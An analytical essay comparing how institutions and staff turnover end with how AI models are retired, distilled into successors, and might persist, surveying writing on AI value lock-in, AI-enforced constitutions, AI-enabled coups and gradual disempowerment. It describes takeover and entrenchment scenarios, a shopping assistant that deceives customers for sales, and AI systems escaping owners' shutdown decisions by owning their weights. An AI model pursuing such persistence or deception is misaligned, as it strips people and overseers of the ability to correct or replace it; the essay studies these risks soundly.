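# Institutional mortality and staff turnover compared with the persistence of AI systems

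## What can end, what can be replaced and what can last

Firms go bankrupt, governments fall, and officials retire or die. Many writers think these endings limit how long a harmful goal can guide those in power. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also withdraw their models, often within two or three years of release, and replace them with newer ones. The two patterns are hard to compare because an ending seldom removes everything, and what remains after a bankruptcy differs from what remains after a model's withdrawal.

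Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Two days later Barclays (2008), a British bank, announced that it had agreed to buy Lehman's North American investment banking and capital markets business. The Trade, a financial magazine, reported that around 10,000 employees would transfer. The Bond Buyer's *Barclays to Acquire Lehman's Broker-Dealer* describes Lehman's North American professionals going back to their jobs as news of the deal came out, although the parent company was bankrupt and a judge had not yet approved the sale.

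Some of Lehman's habits probably moved to Barclays with its staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Barclays to acquire some units of Lehman* (2008) quotes Robert Diamond, then president of Barclays, as saying that his bank would now have the "most productive culture" in the world's major markets, but this is weak evidence because he was praising his own bank's purchase. Skip McGee's later career is somewhat better evidence. McGee was a senior Lehman figure and one of the people with whom Diamond negotiated the purchase. Euromoney's *The hypocrisy of Jenkins revisited* reports his promotion to chief executive of Barclays in the Americas, and it would be surprising if he had brought none of his old ways of working.

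With AI, by contrast, a model can help to train its successor before it is withdrawn. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it had used an earlier model, o3, to write a "synthetic curriculum" that taught GPT-5 complex topics. According to Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, a machine transcript of the event, he also described this as a first sign of a loop in which each generation of models helps to train the next. OpenAI has since scheduled both models for shutdown on 11 December 2026 in its API, the channel through which other companies' software uses its models.

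### The layers of an institution

An institution has a legal body, people, routines and goals. The legal body is the entity a court recognises, such as a company, ministry or state. Routines are the manuals, pay schemes and unwritten ways of deciding that newcomers learn from existing staff. Goals are what the institution works towards in practice, which may differ from what its charter states.

These layers can end at very different times. Lehman's trading business lost its owner within days, and its people scattered or moved, but the legal entity survived. Firstpost's *Lehman Brothers emerges from bankruptcy* puts its staff at 25,000 before the collapse and about 735 at the peak of its bankrupt operations. It was still paying creditors on 2 April 2026, when its 32nd distribution brought the total to $129.5 billion, according to ElevenFlo's *Lehman reports $129.5 billion distributed after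 32nd plan payment*. One disputed claim keeps the case open. A Lehman finance subsidiary announced through Business Wire (2026) that it expected to cease to exist before the end of 2026. Lehman's European arm paid all its creditors in full, with interest, and entered its last wind-down solvent, according to PwC's *Joint Administrators' combined progress and final report* (2025).

Lehman therefore died as a trading bank in 2008, but the company still exists under court supervision some 18 years later. It no longer has its old goal of making money in the markets. Since September 2008 it has existed to sell its assets and pay its creditors.

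Conversely, the head of an organisation can leave while the rest stays. Barclays later replaced Diamond with Antony Jenkins. The Euromoney columnist complained that most of the "gang of 70", the senior bankers whom an outside review had blamed for an ends-justify-the-means culture, probably still worked there. She was only "pretty certain" of this, but her suspicion is reasonable, since a new chief executive inherits thousands of people who learned their jobs under the old one.

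Buyers also choose which parts of an institution to take. American Banker's *Barclays Buying Lehman Brothers Units* reported that the parties expected an asset purchase, in which Barclays would take only the parts of Lehman that it wanted. Contracts and trading positions are easy to select, but habits are harder because no one lists them in the schedule of assets.

### The layers of an AI system

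A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what text a computer will produce in response to a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model again.

The weights start out roughly random. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, the developer then uses example answers, ratings and rewards to push the model towards the behaviour it wants. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that it put Claude Opus 4.7 through substantial post-training to bring its behaviour into line with "Claude's constitution", a document that sets out the values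 the company intends. Developers try to instil goals mainly at this stage, but the model can also acquire an unwanted goal here if the ratings or rewards favour something the developer did not intend.

After training, the developer copies the weights to its servers and makes the model available to users. Each conversation or task is a single run. A run ends when the task ends, usually within minutes or hours, and leaves the weights unchanged. Thousands of runs of one model can take place at once.

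Users interact with a deployed model, which includes the developer's instructions, filters and limits on use as well as the weights. In June 2026, Anthropic released two models with the same weights, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners who defend critical software. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the same weights would still be in use in Mythos 5.

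Retirement is the developer's withdrawal of a model from use, and deprecation is the notice that this will happen. Neither means that the model is deleted. OpenAI uses "shutdown" for the point when a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, is being withdrawn in stages. At the GPT-5 launch, a presenter announced the deprecation of all previous ChatGPT models, including GPT-4o, and asked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to write a eulogy for them. GPT-4o was still on the ChatGPT menu the next winter. By then it accounted for only 0.1 per cent of daily traffic, and OpenAI announced that it would leave the menu on 13 February 2026 but remain in the API (*OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026*, 2026). The API shutdown is set for 14 January 2027, about seventeen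 months after the GPT-5 launch.

A lineage is a chain of models in which developers build each model from the one before or train it on that model's outputs. The best-known method is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Successor training is a broader term for any use of an existing model to produce the next one, whether as teacher, grader, data source, base or researcher.

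The practice is older than GPT-5. Alan Thompson, an independent analyst, reports in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Datasets Likely Used to Train GPT-5* (2024) that Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023 to generate a billion tokens (word-pieces) of textbook-style text, and later raised the amount to 20 billion. He adds that a developer needs to make such a dataset only once and can then train future models on it. The text can therefore outlast the model that produced it and pass from one company to another, as it did from OpenAI's model to Microsoft's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* raises the related question of whether the computing power that went into a large model should count towards the total of a small model trained on its output. The question has no settled answer because the boundary between one model's training and the next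 is blurred.

Still, o3 was only one of several influences on GPT-5. OpenAI lists public internet text, material from partners, and data from users and human trainers among the model's sources. It also made deliberate changes. At the launch, its head of safety training said that GPT-5 was "significantly less deceptive" than o3, and that her team had replaced the older method, under which a model either refused a request or complied in full, with one that allows partial answers. These are a developer's claims about its own product. If they are right, OpenAI did with o3 roughly what Barclays meant to do with Lehman, taking over the useful parts and leaving out others. Experiments on distillation can test whether unwanted traits pass from teacher to student anyway.

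### Misalignment that outlasts its carrier

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that the people it exists to serve did not choose and would not endorse. The term comes from AI research, but it also applies to institutions. A pension fund whose managers steer savers' money to their friends is misaligned, and so is an AI shopping assistant that hides cheaper options because its training rewarded large sales. The definition excludes honest mistakes, such as when a fund pursues the right goal but loses money on a bad forecast.

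Durable misalignment is misalignment that survives the replacement of the people, organisation or model that first had it. It occurs if the fund's managers retire and their successors keep favouring the same friends, or if a new shopping assistant trained on transcripts of the old one also hides the cheap options.

Turnover is the replacement of the people in an institution or of the model in use. Designed turnover is turnover that a rule requires, such as a term limit, compulsory rotation or an expiry date. Most model retirements are not designed turnover. OpenAI's policy sets how much notice customers get before a retirement, at least six months for generally available models and perhaps two weeks for previews, but it sets no maximum length of service. OpenAI replaces models often because it chooses to.

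Entrenchment, the use of a position to make removal or change harder, works against turnover. An official who rewrites the rules for his own dismissal is one example. Its extreme result is lock-in, a state in which nothing is likely ever to displace certain values or power-holders. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on whether advanced AI could make a society's values permanent, defines global value lock-in more exactly. Before it, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The essay uses this definition instead of an earlier one by the philosopher Toby Ord, on which lock-in makes key features of the future almost impossible to change. Whether a change is impossible depends on who is trying to make it, and some of those with the power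 to do so may have been built to dislike it.

### Hazard rate and half-life

Statements about how long things last need a measure. The hazard rate is the chance that something still existing at the start of a period ends during it. The half-life is the time it takes for half the members of a group to end.

Suppose that 1,000 firms face a constant hazard of 7 per cent a year. In the first year 70 of them end, which leaves 930. In the second year the same 7 per cent applies to a smaller group, so about 65 end. After nine years 520 firms remain, and after ten years 484, so the half-life lies between the two. In general, with a yearly hazard h, the share still alive after t years is (1 − h)^t. Setting that share equal to one half gives

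t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h)

and for h = 0.07 the answer is 9.55 years, just under ten.

The group's short half-life is compatible with long lives for its worst firms. The average life is about 14 years, well above the half-life, because a few firms last a very long time. Some 27 of the 1,000 are still going after fifty years, and these probably include more than their share of entrenched firms, because entrenchment lowers a firm's risk of closing.

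A constant hazard also means that a fifty-year-old firm is as likely to fail next year as a new one. People's risk of death, by contrast, rises with age, and real firms may not have a constant hazard either. The idea fits AI models less well, because little is left to chance once a developer has announced a model's retirement date.

A trait's half-life in generations depends on its retention, the share of its strength that passes from one generation to the next. With retention of 80 per cent, a trait keeps 51 per cent of its strength after three generations and 41 per cent after four, so its half-life is slightly over three generations. The half-life in years also depends on how quickly one generation replaces another.

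### What to measure, and three views

The important measure is how long a bad goal keeps power, which can be longer or shorter than its carrier's lifespan. Lehman's legal body has outlived the firm's business goal by 18 years. A model may serve for only sixteen months while its goal carries on in a successor. Weights stored on a disk may preserve a harmful goal perfectly, but the goal affects nobody until someone runs them again. The time a goal keeps power therefore includes only periods when some carrier both holds the goal and has the means to act on it, and these periods can resume after a break.

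Writers who compare institutional turnover with the persistence of AI systems fall roughly into three camps. Some argue that death and turnover have protected societies from permanent misrule, and that AI would remove that protection because, as *AGI and Lock-in* puts it, such systems "wouldn't need to die" and their owners could store copies in many places. Others argue that AI models in practice end much sooner than institutions do, so a lasting goal is more likely to persist in an institution. A third group argues that turnover alone is a weak safeguard in either case, because a goal can persist in rules, routines, training data or successors while the people or models that serve it are replaced.

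## The case that death and turnover protect society, and that AI removes them

*AGI and Lock-in*, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first posted in October 2022, gives the fullest statement of the view that death and turnover protect societies and that AI could end this protection. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they argue, people could build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of values, good or bad, for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be technically possible, and discuss only briefly whether anyone would do it.

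### What has brought regimes down

Finnveden and his co-authors attribute the instability of past states to foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. The Nazi regime, which Hitler meant to last a thousand years, fell after twelve when Germany lost the war. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Foreigners can also change a state without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Rulers die, and their successors may think differently. New technology changes which values prosper. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Rebels succeed when soldiers and police join them or stand aside, or when the regime is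 too weak to resist.

Each of these could stop working. A world government would have no foreign enemies. An AI ruler would not age, and medicine might stop human rulers from ageing. Inventions would no longer upset societies once people had invented everything important, or once one coalition was so strong that no invention could help a rival overtake it. A regime whose soldiers, police and administrators were all AI systems that shared its goals would have no one inside who could betray it.

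By itself, AI removes only death, because software does not age. An AI-run state with strong neighbours would still face invasion, competition and inventions that other countries made first. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that a world government has been feasible for only a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. That is fair, but their conclusion still depends on a world government forming, which has never happened. They are also unsure how much death has mattered, because Bryan Caplan, an economist, thinks succession was the main source of ideological change in the communist powers, while Anders Sandberg's estimates suggest that dictators without ageing would rule only about four years longer on average.

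### Storing a goal without loss

People have mostly passed on their values by teaching them, and each generation teaches imperfectly. Writing helped, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could store its values in an AI system, which would discuss them with the founders at length, including the hard cases, and could then judge new cases.

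Digital error correction lets a computer keep such a mind exactly. Suppose that the computer stores each binary digit, a 0 or a 1, three times, and that each copy has a chance p of flipping by accident before the next check. At the check the computer takes the majority value and rewrites the odd one out. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies have flipped, and the chance of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

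If p is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million. With five copies it is about one in 100 million, and each further pair of copies cuts it by a factor of roughly 300. More efficient codes give similar protection with much less extra storage.

The same method also works for the calculations the mind needs in order to think. A computer can run each part of a program several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware per step grows only with the logarithm of the program's length, so squaring the number of steps doubles the extra hardware each step needs.

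The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but an earthquake can destroy every copy in a building at once. The institution would therefore keep copies in many distant places and replace any that a disaster destroyed. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then remove them all.

This is a large change from human teaching. Even if each generation retains 99.9 per cent of a trait, the trait takes 693 generations to fall to half its strength, and with perfect copying it never weakens. Engineers already use error correction in some critical systems, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on new science.

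### Whether the institution would keep to the goal

Finnveden and his co-authors call their arguments about storing values and resisting outside disruption "solid". They are "somewhat less certain" that people could build AI systems that would share an institution's goals for a very long time.

They doubt this because an AI system that runs an institution has to learn new facts, and learning changes it. Error correction protects a program from accidental damage but not from changes that arise when the program works as it should. If the system's goals are mixed in with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be, some new experience may shift them.

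They propose several safeguards. The institution could often reset its AI systems to a tested state. If a long job made resets impractical, supervisors that had learned less, and so had less chance to drift, could check the work. Many systems with slightly different histories could vote, which would cancel out random drift. If one argument kept changing the systems' minds, a cautious institution could keep that argument away from them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

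Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could remove any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by giving up progress. They put the chance that a society could stay stable for a trillion years at no less than 20 per cent, and above half if contact with alien civilisations does not upset it. They concede that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. The economist Robin Hanson has a different doubt, that complex systems decay.

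The argument also assumes that someone can align an AGI with a chosen goal. Nobody had done so when Finnveden and his co-authors wrote, although they expected that enough time and effort would solve the problem. They think that if people failed, misaligned AI systems would probably rule, so failure would not restore the protection that death and turnover provided. They do not examine whether such systems would keep their goals.

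If a dictator's AI systems do exactly what he wants, they are loyal to him, but this can still be a case of misalignment because the state is pursuing goals that its people did not choose.

### An AI-enforced constitution

The philosopher William MacAskill describes how a government could use AI to make its constitution permanent in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He supposes that one country or alliance dominates the world and trains an AGI to enforce its constitution. It gives the AGI authority over the AI systems in the army and police, and stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places. The enforcers in use keep learning, so their weights change. From time to time, the government loads the original weights and has the original AGI examine the current enforcers. MacAskill compares this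 to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the US Constitution, and asking them what the document means.

Replacing enforcers normally gives their goal a chance to change. Under this design every successor has to satisfy the first enforcer, so the government can replace the models as often as it likes without the goal changing. The weak point is that the first enforcer has no information about events since its training, so someone has to brief it, and the briefing could sway its verdict. Finnveden and his co-authors propose starting several copies, briefing each one differently and comparing their answers. They expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it. MacAskill takes most of this part of his case from their essay, so the two works should count as one argument.

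He calls death a "natural brake" on any set of values. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, he thinks, that regime could last indefinitely. It might well not last, because people's goals are partly about themselves, as Finnveden and his co-authors point out, so copies of one person could come into conflict. A hundred Stalins might each want to be in charge. Stalin would be safer relying on an AGI that cared about his programme and had no ambitions of its own.

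Rulers who accepted death could still choose their successors' values. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation takes over, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. Each generation could then lock its own morality into the next, even in a society without a dictator.

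He also thinks that modest entrenchment can grow. A government that is nearly sure of ten years in power may use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a government with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage would have a half-life of about 66 years if every stage lasted ten years. If each stage instead lasted twice as long as the one before, its yearly risk of losing power would keep falling, and it would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, which would take 10,230 years.

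MacAskill gives better evidence that rulers would want to make a creed permanent than that they could. The wish is plainly old. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his essay, MacAskill writes that he is not very confident that new means of making a creed permanent will arrive, but thinks them likely enough to justify work on them now.

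### Why companies copy themselves badly

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why the best-run company has not cloned itself and taken over every industry. Evolution needs things that vary, face selection and replicate. Companies vary a great deal, and bankruptcy selects among them, but they cannot replicate. A spun-off division may be nothing like its parent, because the parent's strengths were in its people. The earlier essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* makes the same point about chief executives and other key officers, who give a company much of its character and cannot be copied. Skip McGee, for example, could take Lehman's ways to Barclays but not to ten other banks at the same time.

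Branwen thinks a company may also fail to copy itself from one decade to the next. It grows sluggish, and eventually a competitor or a shock puts it out of business.

He was writing about efficiency, but poor copying also limits harm. A fraudulent sales culture depends on the people who practise it. It spreads slowly because each new office has to hire and train its own staff, and it may weaken whenever practitioners leave. Competition cannot gradually perfect the fraud by bankrupting the less successful companies, because the survivors do not produce copies of themselves for the next round to improve. The drawback is that good practices fail to spread for the same reason.

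Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* that companies with only AI staff would escape this limit. An owner could copy one excellent engineer, or a whole team that works well together. Copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, and a central model could absorb what all the copies learned. Firms could then copy their culture and know-how as exactly as they copy code. Patel presents this as casual speculation and gives it a 25 per cent chance of roughly describing how such firms will work.

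A firm of this kind could carry a bad goal much further than Lehman could have. Patel also expects a wider gap between owners and managers, because the AI managers would know everything about the business while shareholders would know no more than they do now. But his essay only partly supports the lock-in argument, because he expects the market to go on selecting among AI firms, and those firms to change faster than human ones. The argument Finnveden and his co-authors make depends on an institution having no serious competitors. In a competitive market, exact copying preserves whatever wins, which may not be the founders' goal.

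### Staff who do not retire, resign or refuse

AI could also remove staff turnover from institutions that otherwise stay as they are. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that advanced AI could do these people's jobs. Human staff retire and make room for others, and they can also resign, leak information or refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse.

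Civil servants provide a milder form of this check. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes how officials with different moral outlooks correct one another and make it easier to question instructions or blow the whistle. It also reports philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's worry that identical AI systems would put this variety at risk. Hartzog and Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that institutions adapt because the people inside them challenge the status quo, and that current AI systems erode this ability to adapt.

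Elections may continue to change the government after AI has replaced much of the bureaucracy. Peterson (2026) models this case formally in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. Today, a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents must persuade many officials to bend the rules in the same direction, and any of them may expose the plan. After automation, a new leader inherits a system that can process large numbers of cases, write plausible reasons and let officials revise a decision until it passes review. In the model, one government sets up the system under pressure to save money, and its successor, which may be autocratic, decides whether to exploit it. Clear rules and records deter open abuse at first, but once they do, further standardisation can raise the risk because a hostile successor can learn from it exactly what reviewers will accept. Later democratic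 governments may find the system hard to unwind.

Peterson does not test any of this on real governments, and he accepts that other standardised procedures can have a similar effect. His result is still a problem for anyone who relies on turnover at the top, because in his model the danger comes when the leader changes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the point from staff to whole populations. It argues that states, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Governments depend on taxes, workers and soldiers, so even autocrats must keep some public support. Harmful systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and ideologies that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI did the work and AI profits supplied the taxes, a harmful system could survive the damage it did,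 even if its rulers were mortal and its AI systems obeyed their owners.

Institutions still depend heavily on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like theirs assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while employers still needed people for essential work, those people would keep some of their leverage.

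AI staff need not obey every order either. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and a state could require its systems to refuse unlawful ones. But those refusals depend on the people who control the training, whereas the South Korean commanders needed nobody's permission to disobey.

### When stability is worth having

Turnover also ends things that people would like to keep. Old age kills good rulers as well as bad ones, and a new generation can lose its parents' respect for human rights as easily as their prejudices. Finnveden and his co-authors grant that people may want to make some rights permanent, or permanently ban any weapon that could destroy civilisation, and that a society may need some stability to stop a worse regime from locking in its own values later. MacAskill adds that rival countries might both gain from a treaty enforced by AI systems, since it could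 spare them a war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, notes that surveillance can entrench a regime but can also expose a group plotting a coup.

Finnveden and his co-authors therefore tentatively favour an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. A society could then replace the accidental protection that death gives it with a deliberate one. But protecting the vote for ever may take some of the same tools as protecting a dictator: loyal AI enforcers, stored originals and constant testing. A government that acquired these tools to protect elections would also have much of what it needed to abolish elections for good. Finnveden and his co-authors note that once a society has paid the fixed costs of such tools, it may be able to make itself stable for far longer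 at little extra cost.

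## The case that AI models end sooner than institutions do

Nobody has built the AI-run state that Finnveden and his co-authors describe. The AI models that companies sell do not last nearly as long as the ministries and firms that use them, so it is reasonable to suspect that a bad goal will last longer in the institution than in the model. Some sceptics add that advanced AI systems would decay with age, or that their values would keep changing even if the systems ran indefinitely.

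### Withdrawal at the owner's discretion

A government that wants to close an agency usually has to pass a law, and it can expect opposition from staff, their union, contractors and the people who use the service. A company that runs out of money can ask a court to hold off its creditors while it reorganises. An AI model has no vote, employment contract, pension or constituency. Its developer can withdraw it after giving customers the notice their terms require, which is often a few months.

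The developer also has strong reasons to retire an old model. It takes up computers that could be running a better one, and customers may leave for a competitor whose model is newer. This competition leads developers to retire even successful models, whereas bankruptcy mostly removes firms that have failed.

A change of model can also be more thorough than a change of staff. A firm that replaces a tenth of its employees each year still has the other nine-tenths to teach newcomers how things are done, but a developer can move every user to a new model on the same day, after testing it and correcting faults found in the old one.

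Gibson (2023) observes in *Synthesizing Methuselah* that designers could give an internal shut-off point to an AI system that could otherwise run for ever. But this leaves the decision to the people in charge. A firm can go bankrupt against the wishes of everyone who works there, whereas a model normally ends only when someone with authority over it wants it to. An owner who likes what a harmful model does can keep it or ask for the same behaviour in the next one. The shopping assistant's replacement, for example, may learn to hide the cheap options even if its developer used nothing from the old one, because the shop still rewards large sales.

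Replacement by the same developer therefore ends a bad goal only some of the time, and the argument depends on how often. Suppose a developer replaces its model every eighteen months, or six times in nine years. If each replacement has an even chance of removing the goal, the goal has less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting nine years. If the chance of removal is only 5 per cent each time, perhaps because nobody is looking for the goal, it has a 74 per cent chance of lasting that long. The firms in the earlier example, with a hazard of 7 per cent a year, have a 52 per cent chance. At this rate of replacement, the goal is less likely than a firm to last nine years only if each new model has more than about a 10 per cent chance of dropping it.

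Defenders of the argument can say that 10 per cent is a low bar for a developer that retrains and tests each new model. That seems right for faults that users complain about, but it is much less certain for faults that users enjoy or that nobody notices.

Withdrawing a model may also become harder as more institutions rely on it. Bales mentions in passing, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, that as AI systems spread into more contexts, the world could become too complex for people to understand or shape. On a smaller scale, a tax office that has built its procedures around how one model behaves will ask the developer to keep that model running, and may pay for it. The office has a minister and a budget to support its request, even though the model itself has no vote.

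But although the tax office needs an AI model, it seldom needs that particular one. Most software that uses a model sends it text and receives text back, so a customer can often switch models by changing a setting and repeating its tests. I expect this to hold while several developers sell similar models, but not if one supplier's model becomes the standard an office uses to check everything else.

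Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks that AI systems with goals unlike ours will probably campaign for legal rights instead of seizing power. He writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that they could then take jobs and own property within existing institutions, and that people might gain from trading with them. An AI system that owned its own weights and could pay for its own computing would no longer depend on an owner's decision to keep it running, so it would have roughly the protections that a company has now.

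### Why Hanson expects old systems to fail

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who once worked as an AI researcher, thinks that complex systems decay as they adapt. Each adjustment to present conditions tends to make the system more fragile and harder to adjust to new ones. Simple things can avoid this because their owners can replace worn parts. With enough money, someone could keep a car or a building in nearly original condition indefinitely. The parts of a firm or a large program are harder to replace cleanly because they depend on one another.

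Hanson explains the mechanism in *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, by separating a system's content from its architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture is everything else. If a shop's program assumes each customer has one address, adding a customer changes only its content, but allowing two addresses changes its architecture, because the billing, delivery and tax sections all rely on there being one. Each section that programmers add on the same assumption makes it harder to drop, and eventually writing a new program takes less work. Programmers can refactor, or tidy, the old one, but Hanson thinks this usually only delays its end.

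*The collapse of complex software* (Lawson, 2022) compares big old systems that no one fully understands with the societies studied by Joseph Tainter, who argued that civilisations keep adding complexity after it stops being worthwhile. Hanson extends the idea to firms, empires and legal codes. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, he treats the emperor Justinian's simplification of Roman law as a rare successful refactoring. Napoleon later adapted the simplified law and spread it across Europe.

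The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015). He points to Linux, an operating system whose core had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers and had become far more flexible since its early days. Programmers manage this complexity by dividing the code into modules, so that a fault in the sound driver, for example, does not spread to the rest of the system. He argues that software fails mainly when people stop updating it and the world around it changes. If updates caused software to age, he says, someone should be able to measure a program's age and show that heavily revised programs wear out sooner. He sees no reason why an AI could not keep learning almost forever.

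Hanson replied nearly a year later that Linux and Lemire's other examples had grown large without changing their core architecture. He argued that such systems last because they suit a stable problem, and that people start again from scratch when the problem changes. Hanson thinks this happens too often to be explained entirely by Lemire's view that young programmers prefer writing new code. This is a fair answer on Linux, but it doesn't provide the measurement Lemire asked for. It also makes the theory hard to refute, since any program that lasts can be said to have an architecture that suited its problem.

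Large AI models may be a special case. In a comment thread on Overcoming Bias, one commenter argues that neural networks, which include these models, do not rot. A small change to a hand-written program often breaks it, but training adjusts a network gradually and each intermediate version still works, so the network can learn a new task using what it already knows. A reply that appears to be Hanson's grants that networks have less architecture than other programs, but expects the same trouble once networks design complex systems themselves. Developers have turned single pretrained models into many products, which supports the first commenter but does not show what would happen to a system that kept learning for centuries.

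### What decay does to a goal

William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) presented his case about lock-in to a wide audience. Hanson replied the day it came out, in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that immortality does not give anyone stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, as do those of individual people. Hanson also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning leaves unchanged, as some writers expect.

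He also denies that immortality would make any one power dominant, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. The only route to lasting dominance he finds in the book is a single AI quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he has long thought unlikely.

His evidence that systems decay is separate from his evidence that values change, and it is mostly about performance. He cites research that found a firm's risk of dying does not depend on its age, although older firms grow more slowly. A sluggish firm can pursue the same bad goal for decades, and its rigidity may even protect that goal. A commenter on Overcoming Bias similarly argues that Blogger, an old blogging service, did not rot but stayed the same while newer services overtook it.

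Decay, then, ends a goal mainly by letting a rival win. Hanson accepts that this doesn't happen when there is no rival. His Overcoming Bias post *What Makes Stuff Rot?* says that global institutions which suppress internal dissent could last a very long time even if badly decayed. Another post, *World Government*, applies the same reasoning to a harmful world government. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admitted that he had missed the most worrying case, a world government that works well and has bad values.

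An owner can also get around decay by restarting from a saved copy. Hanson predicted something like this for emulations, which are computer copies of human brains. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, on Overcoming Bias, he recalls his guess that each emulation would become fragile after a few centuries of experience and be replaced by copies made from fresh scans of young people. If each scan is of the same person, decay ends one run, but the next copy starts with the same goal. MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution also relies on restarting from a saved copy.

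Hanson seems to reply that nothing lasts for ever. In a later Overcoming Bias thread, a commenter suggests that rulers who rotted could hand over to copies of their younger selves. Someone, probably Hanson, concedes in response that immortality might slow growth but denies that it would freeze values permanently. That is a good answer to MacAskill's most extreme claims, but it does little to address the worry that a bad goal could last for 300 years.

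Saved copies have a weakness, which Lemire's account of software explains better than Hanson's. Like MacAskill's first enforcer, a restored system is out of date. The longer it has been in storage, the more it has to learn before it is useful, and that learning may alter its goal. But this weakness depends on the world continuing to change. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that most causes of software rot would disappear in a stagnant economy with no new hardware. A regime that had halted technology to protect its values would have removed much of what makes old weights go out of date.

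Hanson's one clear exception to decay is also a problem for his side. Individual animals age, but generalist species seem to stay adaptable over very long periods, and he infers that anything that lasts so long must have some level that does not decay. A lineage of AI models might be such a level, continuing even as each model goes out of date.

### Groups that never die but keep changing

Matthew Barnett argued that cultural and evolutionary forces could change a civilisation's values a great deal even if people aligned their AI systems, an objection that does not depend on any AI system wearing out. He made it in the comments under Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post about a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Barnett added that civilisation has never had much central control over its cultural values. When another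 commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, answered that groups in power could now be immortal, Barnett replied that he doubted they would be immortal in the relevant sense, which would require them to keep roughly the same form and degree of power over a very long time.

Barnett thinks that some forms of lock-in are likely and that the radical versions are possible but improbable, though he calls these answers "quick and loose". His main support is the historical record, which comes entirely from societies whose members died and taught their children imperfectly. Greenblatt argued that this condition may not hold in future, and Barnett does not explain in his reply why values would change as much without it.

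Values may also change without pressure from a rival. A commenter in the thread where Hanson discusses immortal rulers suggests that a dominant power would want to justify its values to itself. Someone who condemns murder but praises soldiers must either give up one view or find a principle that explains both, and either may change what they believe. An AI government that cared about consistency might revise its values in the same way.

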